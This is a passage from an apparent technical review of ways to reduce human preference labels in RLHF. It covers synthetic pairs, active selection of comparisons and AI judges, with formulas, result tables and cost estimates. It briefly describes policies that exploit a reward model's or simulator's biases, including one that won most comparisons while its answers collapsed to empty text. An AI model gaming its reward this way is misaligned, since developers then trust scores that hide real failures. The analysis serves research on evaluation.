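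If Skywork's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gain of 0.77 on dialogue predicts that people would prefer a typical new choice to a typical old one about 68% of the time. The version in the last row trained a full language model and used an existing reward model to label the new answers, so it had outside information that LENS lacked. It also took 5.2 hours in total, versus 0.4 for LENS.

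The amount of noise matters. With a fourfold expansion of the dialogue data, the best noise variance gave a score of 1.96. A tenth of that variance gave 1.63, because the copies were too similar to the originals, and a hundred times that variance gave 1.51. Adding noise directly to the embeddings, without the compression, barely helped.

A theorem in the paper explains when an artificial pair keeps the right order. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward between the two answers in a pair, as judged by the best reward model of this kind. Then, with high probability,

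$$\Delta_{\text{artificial}} \ge \Delta_{\text{real}} - c_1\,\sigma\sqrt{d} - c_2\,\epsilon$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $d$ is how many numbers the compressed version has, $\epsilon$ is the error in rebuilding, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Suppose the two subtracted terms come to 0.5. A pair with a real difference of 2 keeps its order, but a pair with a difference of 0.3 may be reversed. The close calls, where people's judgement is most needed, are therefore the ones the method is most likely to get wrong.

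The artificial pairs also add no preferences beyond those the labeller expressed. If the labeller clicked the wrong button, every copy repeats the mistake, and the copies don't cover topics missing from the original 1,000 pairs, such as medical advice. They do help a small reward model avoid memorising its 1,000 examples, because they build in the assumption that similar answers deserve similar scores.

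Real labels still help more than expanded ones. When Tao and colleagues started from 100 pairs, a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. On what appears to be the same test, 1,000 real pairs without expansion scored 1.43. GPT-4, not a person, judged the results. It compared two chatbots trained on answers the reward models had picked, and preferred the LENS version to the one based on newly written answers 61% of the time.

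### Several judgements from each label

Human labels can also be used to grade a language model's judgments of answer pairs. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was first trained on examples of written reasoning. The model then judged each labelled pair several times with different prompts and random settings, giving its reasons and a verdict each time, without being shown which answer people had preferred.

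A judgement counts as right if its verdict matches the label. The method also measures how confidently the model wrote its reasoning, and divides both right and wrong judgements into strong and weak ones. It then pairs every right judgement with every wrong one. If two of five judgements are right, one human label yields six training pairs. The model learns from these by a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a bigger gap in level:

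$$w = \log\left(1 + e^{\alpha\,|g^+ - g^-|}\right)$$

A right judgement has a level $g^+$ of 2 if it is strong and 1 if it is weak, and a wrong judgement has a level $g^-$ of −2 if it is strong and −1 if it is weak. With $\alpha = 1$, a pair of strong judgements gets a weight of 4.0 and a pair of weak ones gets 2.1.

The researchers trained on 3,000 pairs picked for quality from a public set of 80,000, and separately on 3,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. They report these accuracies:

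| Test | Llama-3-8B without this training | Ordinary reward model, same pairs | GFRIEND | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 65.0% | 61.2% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.9% | 46.7% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.4% | 44.2% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| Medical questions | 51.0% | 68.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

It is impressive that an 8-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4o after 3,000 labels, but the ordinary reward model used for comparison is too weak to show how many labels the method saves. It did worse than guessing on two tests, which probably wasn't just due to a shortage of labels. In the WorldPM experiments, an ordinary reward model of similar size, trained on 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels and no votes, averaged about 81% on the four parts of RewardBench. The networks and labels were different, but this suggests that the saving is closer to twofold, which is smaller than the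 table implies.

The paper's results from testing the parts separately are also puzzling. The full method scored 83.9%. It scored 66.2% without the weights and 67.9% without the sampled reasoning, both slightly below the ordinary reward model's 68.5%. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the two changes together add about 15 points when neither helps alone.

The method pairs right judgements with wrong ones, as determined by the label, so it learns nothing from a label when all five judgements are the same. This loses little when all five agree with the label, but when all five contradict it, the model has the most to learn from people. Mistaken labels are also a problem, because the model's correct judgements then count as wrong, and the confident ones get the most weight.

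## Can the learner choose which comparisons to buy?

A developer can generate many answers cheaply and pay people to compare only the most informative pairs. In a simulation at Google DeepMind, a method that combined this selection with constant retraining needed less than a tenth as many labels as ordinary RLHF. The evidence from human labels is much weaker. In several tests, choosing pairs this way worked no better than choosing them at random.

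### Which pairs are worth a label?

Two answers from the same model are often nearly identical. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, and the two answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The reward model learns almost nothing from a person's choice between them. Other pairs are so one-sided that the reward model already predicts the choice.

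Active learning means letting the learning program choose which labels to request. One way to do this, which Christiano and colleagues tried with three reward models, is to keep many estimates of the reward. They all fit the labels collected so far, but they differ where those labels provide little evidence. For each candidate pair, every estimate $z$ predicts the probability that a person will prefer A. The program then asks about the pair for which those predictions vary most:

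$$\text{choose the pair with the largest}\quad \operatorname{Var}_z\big[\sigma(r_z(A) - r_z(B))\big]$$

Here is a small case with three estimates and two pairs of summaries:

| Candidate pair | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, slightly different wording | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |
| More detail (A) against more accuracy (B) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

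The average prediction is 0.50 for both pairs, so a single reward model that predicted these averages would make them appear equally uncertain. But the variance is 400 times as large for the second pair, so the program selects that one for labeling.

Suppose the three estimates were equally plausible beforehand and the labeller picks the more detailed summary. The estimates' probabilities are then 60%, 33% and 7%. If the labeller had instead chosen A in the first pair, they would be 32%, 33% and 35%. Systems built from neural networks usually skip this calculation and train every network on the new label. The network that had given the labeller's choice a probability of 0.10 then changes the most.

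### Uncertainty that labels can't remove

The first pair in the table is a near tie. People will keep disagreeing about it however many labels the developer buys, because the summaries are equally good or readers' tastes differ. In the second pair, the uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence, so more labels can reduce it. Gleave and Irving (2022) argue in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that this distinction matters especially for summaries, because some pairs are much closer to a tie than others. A program that requests labels for the pairs that are hardest to predict may therefore spend its budget on near ties.

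*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with robots. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. A popular selection rule is to pick the question that will eliminate the most possible preferences, so the robot might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference between the two speeds. The researchers prove that even two identical movements get the best possible score under this rule.

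They recommend choosing the question with the highest information gain instead:

$$H(\text{choice}) - \text{average}_z\, H(\text{choice} \mid z)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the person's choice. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known exactly. In the table, the information gain is 0.35 bits for the second pair and less than 0.001 bits for the near tie.

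To test this, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot. Each person got 15 questions from each of two rules. They found the information-gain questions easier, and on the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour those questions led to. Neither rule chose questions at random, though. With simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

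A developer can also use the calculation to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost of each question from its information gain and stop when no remaining question is worth its cost. If a bit is worth $10 to the developer, the second pair is worth about $3.50 and the near tie less than a cent, so a $2.50 judgement is worth buying for the second pair but not for the near tie.

### DeepMind's experiments

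*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested several selection rules with simulated raters. For each prompt, a small, fixed language model wrote 100 answers, and ten small networks estimated each answer's reward. The variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which picks two of the ten networks at random and compares each one's top-scoring answer.

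Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the variance rule wasted labels on measuring how good answers were when they were already known to be poor. Simpson and colleagues' interactive method, described earlier, avoids the same waste. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the quality that choosing pairs at random reached with 30,000.

The 2026 experiment by Asghari and colleagues went back to the variance rule, but it also updated the policy, a version of Google's Gemma, as labels arrived. Each cycle had five steps:

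1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. A hundred small networks predict the choice for every pair, and the program picks the pair with the highest variance for each prompt.
3. A simulated person chooses the better answer in each of the 64 pairs.
4. The main reward model and the small networks train on those choices.
5. The policy trains on the updated reward model's predictions.

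The variance rule may suit this design better than the earlier design, since the 16 answers come from an improving policy and fewer of them should be poor. Running 100 estimates adds little computation because they share one large network that reads the text, and together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each estimate combines a fixed random part with a trained part. The trained part learns to offset the random part on answers like those already compared, but the 100 predictions can still differ widely on unfamiliar answers.

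To prevent the collapse that earlier online methods had suffered, Asghari and colleagues made a small change to the training signal for each answer:

$$\text{signal} = P(\text{this answer wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Two answers with winning probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 get signals of +0.2 and −0.2 without $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, for example, the signals would be +0.25 and −0.15. One possible reason this helps is that making a bad answer less likely makes other text more likely, including text that no reward model has been trained to score. A positive $\epsilon$ keeps more of the probability on answers that the policy already writes.

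At $9.40 per comparison, replacing 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000 would reduce the cost from $1.9 million to less than $190,000.

### How much comes from choosing the pairs?

Part of this tenfold saving comes from updating the policy continuously. Choosing which answers to compare also helped, since a version that updated continuously but picked two of the 16 answers at random did worse than the version that chose its pairs. Asghari and colleagues show this difference in a graph but don't say how many labels it saved.

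The savings from continuous updating and from choosing the pairs multiply. Suppose continuous updating alone would have reduced the 200,000 labels to 50,000, a fourfold saving. Choosing the pairs would then account for the reduction from 50,000 to 20,000, a factor of 2.5. We can't tell how the saving actually divides from the version that switched to a new policy after every 25,600 labels, because it hadn't yet made its first switch at 20,000 labels.

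The version that chose its pairs also had a more complex final part in its reward model. This probably doesn't explain its advantage, since the same change didn't improve the other versions.

### Would people give the same result?

The Gemini-based reward model that supplied the choices also judged the finished policies on 1,000 new prompts. Google had trained it on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues chose a reward model much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy so that its choices would be too complex for the policy to imitate easily. They argue that this makes the result more likely to carry over to people, whose choices may be similarly complex.

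That precaution is reasonable, but people differ from a simulator in more than complexity. The simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They include random variation, but not the effects of fatigue, skimming long answers, or standards that drift over 20,000 comparisons. The simulator may also share some of the biases in the human labels it was trained on, and a policy that learned to exploit them would get a higher win rate. Using the same simulator to judge every version doesn't rule this out, because the version that learned fastest could also have learned to exploit those biases fastest.

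A judge that also supplies the labels can miss severe failures. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model whose answers became shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet its win rate was above 70% according to the reward model used in training. Nothing suggests that DeepMind's policy collapsed like this. In one example, it solved a maths problem that the offline policy got wrong. But DeepMind's researchers chose that example, and outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment, because the prompts came from an internal collection and the researchers deliberately left necessary details out of the paper.

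### The thousandfold projection

The much larger figure of 1,000 is a projection. Asghari and colleagues predict that a million labels collected with their method would match a billion collected offline. They fitted this formula separately to the win rates of the two methods:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the policy wins half its comparisons with the starting model, and $b$ sets how quickly its remaining losses disappear.

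The reported tenfold saving and the predicted thousandfold saving imply that each time the new method's labels double, offline training needs about 4.5 times as many labels to match it. If that factor were 3.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 235-fold, and if it were 2, the saving would stay at tenfold. A small error in the fitted curves would therefore change the projection greatly.

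The formula also assumes that both win rates keep approaching 100%. In the 2024 experiments, performance appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models. If offline training levels off too early, even a billion labels won't match the new method. If the new method levels off first, the saving could stop growing long before it reaches a thousandfold. The thousandfold figure is an extrapolation beyond the range of data tested, unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured in the simulation.

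### Other ways to choose

Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work, which used a narrower range of prompts, reported savings of two to five times. The methods differ in what they treat as informative. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (APO, 2024) presents a method with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as does Zhu and colleagues' bound.

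*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends asking about pairs where the model predicts a large difference in reward, which is almost the opposite of the variance rule. Most of these labels are unsurprising if the predictions are good, but a confident prediction that is wrong produces a large correction. In tests on film reviews and Reddit summaries, this method raised win rates by 1–6% on average compared with random choice and a rule based on how varied the model's answers are.

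Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, choose pairs according to how they would change the language model itself. The score for a pair is

$$\big\lVert \nabla r(A) - \nabla r(B)\big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

The gradient $\nabla r$ lists how the reward would respond to a small change in each adjustable parameter. The matrix $V$ records the directions that earlier pairs covered, so a pair scores highly if it would teach the model something different. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also rescale the gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise the length of an answer would affect its chance of selection.

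The idea resembles classical experimental design, in which statisticians plan measurements that together provide evidence about every unknown. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies that theory to reward models, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes several other recent adaptations.

In each round of the ActiveDPO tests, the program chose 50 of 3,000 pairs for labeling. Lin and colleagues report that, across three language models and two tasks, ActiveDPO consistently produced higher-scoring answers than random choice and the two earlier methods. But here too, a reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results. The comparison with APO is also uneven, because APO kept using old answers while ActiveDPO generated new ones in every round. On one language model, Llama-2, the method that looks for large predicted differences did worse than random choice.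 Lin and colleagues suggest that its predictions became more accurate as training continued, so it increasingly chose pairs whose labels it could already predict.

### When random choice does as well

Gleave and Irving tested the variance rule on real human judgements, using OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They hid each label until the program selected that pair. At each step, the program chose one of 16 random pairs, until it had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the variance rule, or by either of two other rules, did not predict unseen choices significantly better than models trained on randomly selected pairs.

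The variance itself seems to have been the main problem. In a separate test with simulated labels, the correlation between the networks' disagreement and their actual error rose from 0.25 with three networks to 0.36 with 42. Even at best, then, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The networks all started as copies of the same language model, and the researchers suspect that they remained too similar for their disagreement to show where they were likely to be wrong.

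DeepMind's later system may measure uncertainty better because it has 100 estimates, each with different fixed random parts. It can also choose among newly generated answers. Gleave and Irving had to choose from stored pairs, which may have led them to underestimate how useful selection is. But all 100 of DeepMind's estimates depend on the same large network to process the text, so they could share its errors.

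Other studies have also found that selection methods don't always beat random choice. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a standard information-gain rule had no advantage over random choice on Reddit summaries, though it did help on data unlike the training set. The paper's own method, which chose a more varied set of prompts, beat the standard rule. In a study described earlier, none of the selection methods tested had an advantage with crowd labels, and Christiano and colleagues had mixed results with games and robots.

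Oh and colleagues compared random and active choice with labels from reward models and GPT-5 models, using language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active choice did not consistently improve results. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after training on actively chosen ones. The researchers think that fresh answers from a capable model are already informative enough for random choice to work well.

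Their selection rule picked prompts with varied answers and then pairs with large predicted differences in reward, so the experiment doesn't test the variance rule. However, it did suggest that active choice may make training more stable, even if it doesn't save labels. With a weak reward model as the judge, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost an average of 12 percentage points on general ability tests over three runs when trained on random pairs, but 0.4 when trained on chosen pairs. The random-pair results varied widely between runs, some of which collapsed.

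### The costs of choosing

Frequent updates are hard to combine with ordinary labelling contracts. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 batches. If 64 people are always ready and each comparison takes five minutes, the labelling takes at least 26 hours. If batches arrive weekly, as they did for Llama 2, it takes six years. Larger batches reduce the waiting, but the program has to choose many pairs before it learns from any of them, and several may provide much the same information. ActiveDPO reduces this repetition by updating $V$ after each selection, without waiting for the label. Frequent updates also leave little time to find careless labellers before their choices affect training, as Ziegler and colleagues discovered.

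The extra computing matters less when people supply the labels. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, one cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active choice and 9 seconds with random choice. At a hypothetical processor price of $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, much less than one $2.50 judgement. The computing would cost more with larger language models, but a method that reliably reduced the number of human labels needed could easily save more than the extra computing costs.

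Harder comparisons could cost more to label. One of DeepMind's prompts is about why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933. The pair of answers with the lowest variance contains two nearly identical sentences, which a person can compare in seconds. The pair with the highest variance contains two longer explanations, each supported by different evidence from the article. If chosen pairs took twice as long to judge, a tenfold saving in labels would be only a fivefold saving in paid time. If people also agreed on 65% of the chosen pairs instead of 73%, each label would carry about a third less information, and the saving would fall to about threefold. Chosen pairs might instead be easier to judge, as they were in the robot study, but a simulator can't measure how long people need to read them.

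Labels chosen for one model may also be less useful for the next. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of the same Gemma model on different examples, then gave both the same three sets of preference labels. One set produced the best results for one version and the worst for the other. A developer who expects to reuse labels may therefore also want to buy some for randomly chosen pairs.

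## Can AI judges supply the labels?

For summaries and chat replies, a capable language model can choose between two outputs about as reliably as a paid labeller, for cents instead of dollars. In the first direct test, policies trained on AI labels did about as well as policies trained on human labels. But an AI judge's mistakes are often systematic, so buying more of its labels doesn't remove them, and developers still need human labels to find them.

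### How a language model labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a full procedure for getting preference labels from a language model. The prompt contains instructions, the source text and two numbered summaries, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". A program then reads the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next word, and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 become a 60% preference for the first summary.

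The order of the summaries affects which one an AI judge prefers. Lee and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2 about each pair twice, once in each order. The largest version picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. To offset this, they averaged the two results. If a judge gives a summary 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the summary's label is 0.65.

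Averaging the labels from both orders removes the advantage of a position, but a judge that always picked the first summary would then give every pair a label of 0.5, which carries no information about which summary is better. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

The reward model trains on the averaged label, $q$, with a small change to the usual loss:

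$$\text{loss} = -q\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q)\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

With an AI label of $q = 0.65$, the loss is smallest when A scores 0.62 higher than B, so the label records how close the choice was as well as which response was preferred. A person's click counts as $q = 1$, which always pushes the scores further apart.

The prompt matters too. Asking PaLM 2 to explain its reasoning before choosing the better summary raised its agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The researchers used 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons per task to test the prompts, so this method still needed some human labels.

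### Constitutional AI and the first direct test

AI feedback began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without human labels of harm. The developers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model used it to label responses for harmlessness. People still labeled responses for helpfulness. Anthropic's aims included fixing the evasive answers of its earlier assistant and letting developers change the goal without collecting new human labels each time.

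That work didn't test AI labels against human ones. Lee and colleagues did, by training small PaLM 2 policies on one or the other and asking people to rank the results:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

Part of the improvement on summaries came from length. Correcting for length lowered the first two win rates to 59% and 61%, and the policy trained on AI labels then won 47% of the time against the one trained on human labels. On harmlessness, people judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

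The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries), but the policies trained with them were about equally good. This is another case where a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be.

Lee and colleagues also compare PaLM 2's best agreement with human labels (78%) to the 73–77% agreement between people in OpenAI's summary project. The comparison favours PaLM 2 because Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, whereas OpenAI's figures include harder pairs, on which people agree less.

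AI judges can also help when labels go out of date. In one version, the researchers dropped the reward model and had the smallest PaLM 2 score each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the same judge's stored labels 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Scoring every new output avoids relying on old pairs, but the developer has to run the judge throughout training.

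### What an AI label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 made the labels, and the human figure on Google's price list for human annotation. At those prices, labelling OpenAI's 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people.

Prices have since fallen from the $30 per million input tokens that GPT-4 cost. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists 21 judges that cost between $0.15 and $5 per million in April 2026. A pair like the one in the worked example, which takes a person five minutes, might need 2,000 tokens of text and instructions, or 4,000 if the judge reads it in both orders. At $5 per million tokens, judging both orders would cost 2 cents per pair, so 50,000 pairs would cost $1,000, compared with $470,000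 for human labels.

This estimate leaves out the judge's output, which costs little if the judge gives only a verdict. If the judge wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each order of the responses, at a hypothetical $25 per million tokens, the label would cost 7 cents.

The savings make AI labels attractive to teams without an established labelling operation. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. He adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mix of human and AI labels those laboratories use for their latest models.

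### How well do current judges agree with people?

Norman and colleagues tested the 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements. One test, MT-Bench, uses choices by human experts. Another, JudgeBench, has objectively correct verdicts in areas such as mathematics and code. Position bias is how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% when the judge saw every pair in both orders:

| Judge | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Correct verdicts (JudgeBench) | Position bias (points) |
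|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 |

GPT-5.4 (2026) was much better than GPT-4o (2024) at finding correct answers but agreed with people's choices hardly more often. Noise in those choices may explain this, because it limits how often even a perfect judge could agree with them.

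The paper's main conclusion is that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability, because kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. Chance explains only part of the gap between agreement and kappa, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. The agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while the kappas apparently include them, so failure to recognise ties probably explains much of the rest.

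AI judges are very consistent, which their supporters count as an advantage over tired or careless people, but consistent judges can still be biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave the same verdicts in more than 95% of repeated tests while strongly favouring the answer in one position. Repeating the question doesn't reveal this bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which checked each verdict against the answers' actual lengths, found that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it. A developer's choice of judge could therefore affect whether a policy learns to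 pad its answers. *Judging the Judges* also found that judges differed in how much they favoured particular model families, and the favoured family was not always the judge's own.

Asking several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they always err on the same pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. It also cites evidence that a panel of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias.

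### Many biased labels or a few noisy ones?

Suppose that a developer wants to know how often people prefer an accurate summary to a more detailed one. The true figure is 60%, but an AI judge picks the accurate summary only 55% of the time, so its bias is 5 percentage points. With $n$ labels, the typical error in the estimate is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $b$ is the bias and $p$ is the share of labels that favour the accurate summary. The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first doesn't.

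At $2.50 per judgement, $1,000 buys 400 human judgements, which give an error of about 2.4 points if people have no bias of their own. The same money buys 50,000 AI labels at 2 cents each. Their random error is only 0.2 points, but the total error stays at 5. A small human sample can match even an unlimited number of AI labels:

| Bias of the AI judge | Human judgements that give the same error | Cost at $2.50 each |
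|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 24 | $60 |
| 5 points | 96 | $240 |
| 2 points | 600 | $1,500 |
| 1 point | 2,400 | $6,000 |

This comparison favours people for a single kind of choice, but a reward model for a chatbot has to learn about many. With 200 kinds of choice, matching an AI judge that has a bias of 5 points on each takes 19,200 human judgements, which cost $48,000. If the judge's bias is only 2 points, matching it takes 120,000 judgements and costs $300,000. AI labels are most useful when a developer needs to cover many kinds of choice and the judge's bias is small.

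A developer could also have people label a sample of the pairs, measure the judge's average bias and subtract it. If the judge and people agree on 80% of pairs, this takes 18% fewer human judgements than using people alone for the same precision, or 35% fewer with the best weighting of the two sources. At 95% agreement, the saving is about 80%. Current agreement rates are closer to 80% than 95%, so this correction still takes a lot of human work.

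*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's textbook, describes AI feedback similarly. The AI judge's probability of choosing an output replaces the human probability, and the question is how the difference between the two affects what the policy learns. The review cites 2026 research with mathematical guarantees for recovering human preferences from many biased AI labels and a few good human ones.

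Lee and colleagues warn that policies may also amplify a judge's biases. They say carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

Simply combining human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both, the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

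Routing instead sends each pair to whichever source is likely to judge it better. Suppose that an AI judge is right on 95% of 7,000 easy pairs and 60% of 3,000 hard ones, while people are right on 84% of both:

| Who labels the pairs | Correct labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels all 10,000 | 8,450 | $200 |
| People label all 10,000 | 8,400 | $25,000 |
| AI labels the easy pairs, people the hard ones | 9,170 | $7,640 |

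If people were right on only 70% of the hard pairs, routing would give 8,750 correct labels, a much smaller gain for the same money. The developer also has to identify the pairs that are hard for the judge without paying people to check every pair.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of answers and trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for labels that conflicted with the reward model's scores. If GPT-4o had labeled answer A as better but the reward model scored A well below B, the label didn't fit GPT-4o's usual pattern and was probably a mistake.

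The method automatically reverses the most strongly contradicted labels and sends the next most contradicted ones to people. The next reward model trains on the human answers, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

The method is best at finding isolated mistakes. If GPT-4o always overrated long answers, the reward model would learn to do the same, so the biased labels would look reliable. Xu and colleagues guard against a serious mismatch by having people check a sample of the reliable-looking labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check could reveal a judge that had misunderstood the task but would probably miss a modest bias.

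### Did RLTHF need only 6–7% of the human labels?

The paper claims to match full human annotation with 6% of the labels on Anthropic's dialogue data (about 9,700 of 161,000) and 7% on OpenAI's summaries (about 6,500 of 93,000). Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries.

But Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for this experiment. They trained a reward model on all the existing ones, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They used the resulting labels both as the "human" answers and as the standard for measuring accuracy.

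Each simulated human answer therefore drew on a reward model trained on the full dataset, so a developer starting without labels couldn't get answers like these. The researchers reversed the labels because the originals contained many errors, but real annotators would make errors too, especially on the hard pairs selected for them. If a developer needed three people per pair to get answers this clean, the method would use 18–21% as many judgements as labelling every pair once.

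They also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not a person, judged how often each policy beat the starting model:

| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% human labels, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, unaltered | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

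RLTHF did better than random selection with the same number of simulated human labels, so its method for finding mistakes seems useful. On summaries, however, GPT-4o's labels alone did about as well as the full set of unaltered human labels. This agrees with the earlier PaLM 2 result and leaves little for targeted human labels to improve. On dialogue, the policy trained only on GPT-4o's labels was no better than the starting model.

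The experiment supports choosing which AI labels to check, but it doesn't establish that a developer could replace 161,000 real human labels with 9,700.

### From human-checked pairs to 26 million

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used people to guide a much larger AI labelling project for the family of reward models described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of which already had human or AI labels.

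In the first stage, people checked a set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine to check facts and could consult language models, but made the final decision themselves. Several language models then labelled other pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these AI labels and tested it on the human-checked pairs.

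For each human-checked pair that the reward model got wrong, the program retrieved up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label next. If the reward model gave the right answer a probability of 0.7, the program retrieved up to three. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about 1 million pairs, counting both human and AI labels.

The second stage needed no human work. If the reward model agreed with a public pair's existing label, the program could keep the pair without relabelling it. Otherwise, language models judged it again. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, helped filter the results. The two stages together kept 26 million of 40 million pairs.

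An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8, and Skywork's earlier model of the same size averaged 69.1. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs hadn't improved the reward model.

In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues say they didn't get satisfactory results from fully automatic labelling. They also say they couldn't afford to use the latest reasoning models at scale, so stronger judges might now do better.

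The human advantage depended heavily on how people worked. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had AI-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they had the full rules and tools. The three groups of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be due to chance. Quick, unaided human labels may therefore add little to what AI judges supply, but carefully researched ones may be worth paying for.

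## Do written rubrics and automatic checks remove the need for preference labels?

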